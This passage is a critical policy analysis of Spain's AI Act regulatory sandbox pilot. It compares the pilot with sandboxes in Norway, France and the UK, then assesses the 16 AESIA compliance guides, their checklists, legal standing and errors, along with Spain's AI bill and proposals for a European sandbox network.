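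| | Spain | Norway | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Decree 2023, testing 2025 | 2020 | 2021 for digital health, 2023 for AI in public services | Spring 2024, for 12 months |
| Purpose | Trying out the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Guidance on data protection in AI | Guidance on data protection | Informal advice on questions that concern at least two regulators |
| Legal relief | None | No exemptions, but the authority does not intend to take corrective measures during participation | None | None; regulators can still act later |
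| Projects already on the market | Accepted | No stated bar | Not accepted | No stated bar |
| Published results | Guides and a general report | An exit report for each project | A summary of the work and recommendations on the projects | Each question and answer, without confidential details |

None of the four sandboxes suspends the law for its participants. The French authority says its programme is a sandbox but not a "regulatory sandbox", because data protection law does not let it lift any legal restriction. Spain's lack of legal relief was therefore normal for European AI sandboxes, although it looks odd compared with the financial sandboxes that made the idea popular. Norway comes closest to offering relief. Derechos Digitales reasonably observes that a promise not to intervene may have much the same effect as an exemption.

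Spain did more than the other countries to establish its programme in law. It was the only one to explain in a legal text why a sandbox was necessary, and the only one to state publicly who pays if a participant's system harms someone. Its check was also more demanding on paper than the British service, in which regulators answer a question and expressly do not audit the product.

It is too early to usefully compare Spain's pilot with national sandboxes set up under the AI Act itself, because member states have until August 2027 to open theirs.

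The sandboxes differ most in what they publish. Norway's authority offers guidance in return for "full openness about the assessments", and its exit reports let another company with a similar product follow the reasoning. Spain promised its participants confidentiality, which may have persuaded them to reveal more to SEDIA. A maker of facial recognition might well have refused the Norwegian terms. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from finding out how far any system fell short at the start, which requirements its plan covered, what the company changed, or whether SEDIA treated Airbus and a small start-up alike.

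Even the completion figure is hard to interpret without such results. SEDIA chose fairly mature systems from companies that could write a good application, and such companies might have managed the requirements without help. A fair test would compare them with similar companies that stayed outside. SEDIA could run one with the eight applicants that passed but got no place. If Galicia's health service needed much longer than Bit&Brain to meet the same requirements, that would be modest evidence that the sandbox helped. No such follow-up has been announced.

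Spain is not the only country with this weakness. Derechos Digitales found no impact studies from the French authority on its earlier sandbox rounds, and it cites the scholar Walter Johnson's complaint that enthusiasm for sandboxes rarely comes with measures of their success. Each regulator designs its sandbox to suit its own needs, so the results are hard to compare even when regulators publish them.

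### Was Spain's the first?

The ministry called the pilot the EU's first AI sandbox when it announced the participants. When the pilot closed, the ministry called it Europe's first, which is wrong on any ordinary reading. Norway, which is in Europe but not in the EU, opened a sandbox for AI and data protection in 2020, more than four years before SEDIA admitted its first company. The British pilot was due to end at about the time the Spanish companies started.

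Whether Spain's sandbox was the first in the EU depends on what counts as an AI sandbox. France's data protection authority invited AI projects for public services in 2023, after Spain had announced its pilot but well before Spain tested anything. The French programme doesn't count if a sandbox must be about AI law in particular, and Spain's was the only one of the four built to try out the AI Act. It is accurate to call Spain's "the first pilot of a sandbox for the AI Act", which is close to the wording used at the 2022 launch.

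## The 16 compliance guides and their use in Spain and the EU

The guides are the only results of the pilot that outsiders can read in any detail. According to AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act*, SEDIA published them with help from AESIA and other market surveillance authorities. Law firms, however, usually credit them to AESIA alone. Two guides introduce the AI Act, thirteen explain particular duties, and the last is a manual for checklists. The page counts below come from the law firm Alston & Bird and add up to 761.

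| Guide | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to the Act | various | 26 |
| 2 | Practical examples | various | 21 |
| 3 | Conformity assessment | 43 | 47 |
| 4 | Quality management | 17 | 44 |
| 5 | Risk management | 9 | 63 |
| 6 | Human oversight | 14 | 36 |
| 7 | Data and data governance | 10 | 79 |
| 8 | Transparency | 13 | 56 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 15 | 62 |
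| 10 | Robustness | 15 | 73 |
| 11 | Cybersecurity | 15 | 79 |
| 12 | Records and logs | 12 | 34 |
| 13 | Monitoring after sale | 72 | 38 |
| 14 | Reporting serious incidents | 73 | 25 |
| 15 | Technical documentation | 11 | 62 |
| 16 | Checklist manual | various | 16 |

A provider of a high-risk system needs nearly all of this guidance, but guide 2 links a deployer's duties to only three technical guides, those on human oversight, records and serious incidents (AESIA, 2025).

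### From a legal article to a risk score

Guide 5, AESIA's *Guía de gestión de riesgos* (2025), covers the duty to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. It quotes Article 9, matches each of the article's paragraphs to a section of advice, and applies the advice to a fictional program that helps employers decide whom to promote.

The company that makes the software first decides how much risk it will accept (its risk appetite). It rates the probability of each risk from 1 to 3 and the impact from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two, so the highest score is 15. In the example, the company sets its appetite at 4 because a bad promotion decision can violate a worker's rights.

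It then lists the system's components and looks for threats to each. One threat is that whoever holds the training data leaks employees' personal details, deliberately or by accident. Nobody controls access to the database, so the company gives a leak the highest probability, 3. It rates the impact at 4, since a leak would violate the right to data protection. The resulting score of 12 is three times what the company is willing to accept.

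The company therefore restricts access to the data according to each person's role. This makes a leak less likely and lowers the score to 4. The company can stop there, but it has to document the remaining risk and inform the deployer of it. Its evidence of compliance is a spreadsheet of risks, scores and measures, with a schedule for carrying out the measures and indicators of whether they work.

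A company that has never managed risks formally could copy these steps, which is an advantage over reading Article 9 alone. But the numbers look more objective than they are. AESIA calls the scoring qualitative and subjective, and the company chooses both the scores and the threshold. The method also treats a serious but improbable harm the same as a minor but fairly likely one, since both can score 4.

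The example also includes a harder risk, that the training data over- or under-represents some group and the software discriminates against certain employees. The company scores this risk at 9, well above its appetite, but a company with an appetite of 9 could accept the discrimination and do nothing. The main text never shows how to reduce the risk. It continues with the leak and refers readers to an accompanying spreadsheet for the full exercise. Access controls are a standard remedy for leaks, but a provider whose software recommends fewer women for promotion must find out why and decide what a fair result would be.

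Guide 6, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), goes through Article 14 in the same way, interpreting each paragraph and then suggesting measures. The article requires the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For this the guide recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether its users still think for themselves. The provider of the promotion software could insert some plainly bad recommendations and count how many managers approve them. That count would be better evidence of oversight than a written procedure, because it measures what people do.

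### How the checklists turn gaps into a plan

Each technical guide except the one on conformity assessment has its own checklist, an Excel file with nine tabs. Five tabs contain instructions and background, and the company fills in the other four. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) explains the procedure.

For every recommended measure, the company rates the difficulty of applying it (high, medium or low) and its own progress on a scale from L1 to L8. L1 means the company has neither documented nor implemented the measure, L5 means it has done both, and L6 means it has implemented the measure without documenting it. L8 means the measure is unnecessary for this system. The spreadsheet uses the answer to fill in a column for the adaptation plan, and the company adds deadlines and the effort required.

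If the promotion software already had access controls but nobody had documented them, the company would choose L6 and would mostly have documentation left to do. If the company had no method for finding bias in its data, it would choose L1 and plan both the technical work and the documentation.

Companies can also propose their own measures. In the sandbox, SEDIA decided whether to accept these and was to consult outside experts before rejecting any. The manual invites any company to use the checklists, but outside the sandbox nobody approves additional measures or questions an L8 rating. The ratings also record only whether a measure exists, not whether it works, so a provider could honestly report L5 for every measure and still sell an inaccurate system.

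### How much the guides owe to the testing

The guides came only partly from the sandbox, because SEDIA had technical guides ready before the companies started in April 2025. The final set came out eight months later. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) presents the guides as the result of the sandbox's "work, learning and experience". Guide 2 calls the earlier versions "precursors" and credits participants, technical consultants, experts and authorities with helping to develop the published ones.

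Some of the text is clearly older than the pilot. Guide 2 warns that a faulty insulin pump could endanger the life of "the person responsible for the deployment", although it names the hospital as the deployer. The sentence presumably said "user", the draft law's word for the deployer, before someone replaced the term throughout. Guide 6 places the high-risk requirements in the Act's "second chapter", where the drafts had them, but they are in Chapter III of the final Act.

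The guides also use invented examples rather than participants' own systems. They share five: the promotion software, the insulin pump, a facial-recognition system for recording working hours, a system that decides on social benefits, and one that estimates whether a police complaint is false. Guide 6 states that its examples do not reflect real experiences. This is understandable given the decree's confidentiality rules, but readers cannot learn from the examples what Herta or Tucuvi found difficult.

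The pilot's influence is clearest in the checklists. The manual describes them as "successfully tested in the sandbox". It also says experience showed that companies were already using valid measures missing from the guides, so the spreadsheet has room for additional ones. Testing probably had the least influence on the guides about monitoring after sale and about serious incidents, because SEDIA had planned the monitoring phase for the end of the programme.

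AESIA's announcement also says that participants were able to check their systems through simulated conformity assessments, and that the tests covered error rates, robustness and demographic bias as well as documents. If these assessments took place, the pilot examined more than paperwork, at least for some systems. However, AESIA gave no results, and the checklist manual published the same month calls the sandbox a "theoretical testing environment".

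The testing probably improved the guides, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The guides have only one date, 10 December 2025, and no list of changes, and SEDIA does not seem to have published the preliminary versions. Comparing the preliminary and final versions would show which advice was kept after testing with twelve real products.

### Legal standing and the promised revision

The guides are not binding. A provider that follows them gains no presumption of compliance, and a market surveillance authority could still find its system in breach. Their main purpose is to help companies until harmonised standards are ready. Guide 5 refers to a European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, which was still a draft in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to the checklist manual, the standards are expected to describe what a company must achieve, and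 the guides to give more detail on how. The guides could then remain useful after the standards arrive, if SEDIA and AESIA keep them consistent with the standards.

Each guide also includes a commitment to update it once the EU approves the Digital Omnibus. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Aquí Europa, *La UE aprueba definitivamente el paquete de simplificación de la normativa*, 2026). That month, the law firm HSF Kramer combined all 16 guides into one English document and described the update as still to come. It is unclear whether AESIA has since issued the update.

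Readers of the December 2025 edition should check its dates, because guide 1's section on when each duty begins (AESIA, 2025) was written before the Omnibus changed the deadlines. Under *Article 14* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the human oversight duty will now apply to the promotion software from 2 December 2027, but to the insulin pump only from 2 August 2028, because the pump is high-risk as a medical device. The article still opens with the sentence that guide 6 quotes, so the advice on oversight is probably less out of date than the timetable.

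The ministry has produced newer guidance for public administrations. Its *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, November 2026) covers their duties for high-risk systems, the deadlines and buying AI systems. It does not replace the technical guides for companies that build such systems.

### The claim about the Commission's guidelines

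AESIA's *Resources for using AI* says the guides "will provide a basis" for the Commission's working group to develop European guidelines, but cites no Commission document to support this. Those guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026. At the pilot's launch in 2022, the Commission said only that the results "may be used", and the checklist manual lists influence on EU rules and standards only as one of the sandbox's aims.

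The influence we can trace went from the Commission to Spain. Guides 1 and 2 refer readers to guidelines that the Commission had already published on banned practices and on what counts as an AI system. The Commission may well have read the Spanish guides, since its AI Office advised during the pilot, but that would not mean it used them as a basis for its own. Good evidence that it did would be a passage in the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems that adopts something distinctive from the Spanish guides, such as the forced error mode, or a statement from the Commission that it had drawn on them.

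The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública also said in December 2025 that an EU report on the Digital Decade had recognised the project as pioneering. That praise is for running a sandbox early and is little evidence of the guides' quality.

### Reception and usability

Lawyers have commented favourably on the guides. Alston & Bird called them highly detailed and particularly useful, and said companies outside Spain and the EU can use them too. HSF Kramer recommended reading them together to see how the requirements connect. Neither firm criticised the guides or reported on a client that had tried them. Law firms also have some incentive to welcome the guides, because companies may want help applying them.

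The guides' length is a problem for small firms, which were supposed to benefit most. A start-up with ten employees may have nobody who can work through 761 pages and a dozen checklists. AESIA advises newcomers to risk management to read guide 5 twice, the second time alongside the spreadsheet. The ministry says the guides are modular, with different levels of detail for different companies, and guide 5 allows a company to consider cost when choosing measures. Those features are sensible, but neither the ministry nor AESIA has published an estimate of the hours or money that compliance takes, which the sandbox participants could have supplied.

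The editing is poor in places. Guide 5 refers readers to section 5.5 for measures against risk, but that section does not exist and the correct one is 4.5. The introduction to guide 6 wrongly describes it as a guide to transparency. The English versions also contain what look like machine translation errors. In guide 2, the word for a numbered point in an annex appears as "Aloof", and one of AESIA's web pages calls the Omnibus the "Digital Bus". Most of these mistakes are harmless, but confusing the patient with the deployer is not, because the deployer has legal duties.

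Mistakes of this kind will matter more once Spain can fine companies. Under the government's AI bill, failures of human oversight, documentation or monitoring after sale would be serious infringements, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, according to Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026). The guide to reporting serious incidents is the shortest of the thirteen technical guides, though a provider that failed to report one could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

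### The report of conclusions

The decree required SEDIA to publish a general report on the sandbox's conclusions. When the guides came out, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública said they contained these conclusions. It did not say whether a separate report would follow, and it is unclear whether one has.

The guides are a poor substitute for a report on the pilot. They appeared six months before it ended, so they cannot cover the final checks or the reasons only eleven systems finished. Guide 2 comes closest, with a few pages on how SEDIA selected the companies, organised the work in five phases and appointed 40 expert advisers in June 2025, but it contains no findings about the companies' systems.

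SEDIA should have enough data for a useful report, because the checklists were designed to record each system's state at the start. If the companies filled them in as planned, SEDIA could publish how many of the twelve systems began at L1 on each requirement and how many had reached L5 by June 2026, without identifying any participant. Other companies could use these totals to see where to expect the most work, and they would be the first public figures on whether participants improved.

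### The AI bill and the next sandboxes

The bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026 would create a permanent system for future sandboxes. AESIA would run the one that the AI Act requires, taking over the role that SEDIA had in the pilot. Other authorities could open sandboxes in their own fields, as Management Solutions explains. For instance, the Bank of Spain could run one for credit scoring, and the data protection agency could run one for the systems it supervises.

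An authority that opens a sandbox would have to notify, through AESIA, the Commission's AI Office and the AI Board, which brings together the member states. It would also have to publish a report every year and show that it has enough resources. The reporting duty is a clear improvement on the pilot, in which companies worked for fourteen months without any public account of how their systems were doing. The value of the reports will depend on their content, since an authority could satisfy the duty with a list of participants and events.

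In La Moncloa's slides on the bill, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, the government promises that these sandboxes will bring shorter times to market and the "elimination" of regulatory risks. The second promise is wrong, because participants would still be liable for harm. The AI Act's exit reports could plausibly speed up market entry, but the pilot provides no evidence of this. Its participants received no such reports, and nobody has published how long their products took to reach customers.

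The bill was still in committee in August, and there seems to be no call for a second round yet. Spain must have the mandatory sandbox running by August 2027. The pilot took seventeen months from its decree to its first participants, and at that pace AESIA would miss the deadline even if it started now.

### Hidalgo's case for a common European infrastructure

Justo Hidalgo (2026), in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, argues that Europe should go beyond separate national programmes and build a common architecture for sandboxes. Hidalgo directs AI policy work at Adigital, a Spanish association of digital companies. He wants this architecture to be a stable part of how Europe governs technology, so that authorities learn from supervising products and companies can bring complex systems to market more easily. He insists that it would improve the support companies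 receive without relaxing the rules, and he thinks Spain can help design it.

The case for common methods is good. A company like Veridas, which checks customers' ages, may want to sell the same product in several countries, and gains little if each authority asks for different evidence. Shared methods would also make it harder for companies to seek out the most lenient sandbox. EU law already provides part of what Hidalgo wants, through mutual recognition of participation and the option of a sandbox run by the AI Office. His proposal would add permanence and a shared way of working.

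Cost is a serious objection to a permanent European network. Spain appointed 40 unpaid experts for twelve systems and turned away eight applicants that had passed. A permanent network could not count on so much free advice, and admitting only a few companies would give them an advantage over their competitors. A common method would also spread its weaknesses. If every authority adopted the scoring in guide 5, companies across the EU could set their own threshold for discrimination and present the result as good practice.

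The learning that Hidalgo hopes for also depends on openness. An authority in Portugal or Poland can read the Spanish guides today, but it cannot find out which measures the twelve companies tried and abandoned, or what SEDIA told them when they fell short. A common infrastructure would need to let authorities share that information, but the Spanish decree allowed very little of it to leave SEDIA.
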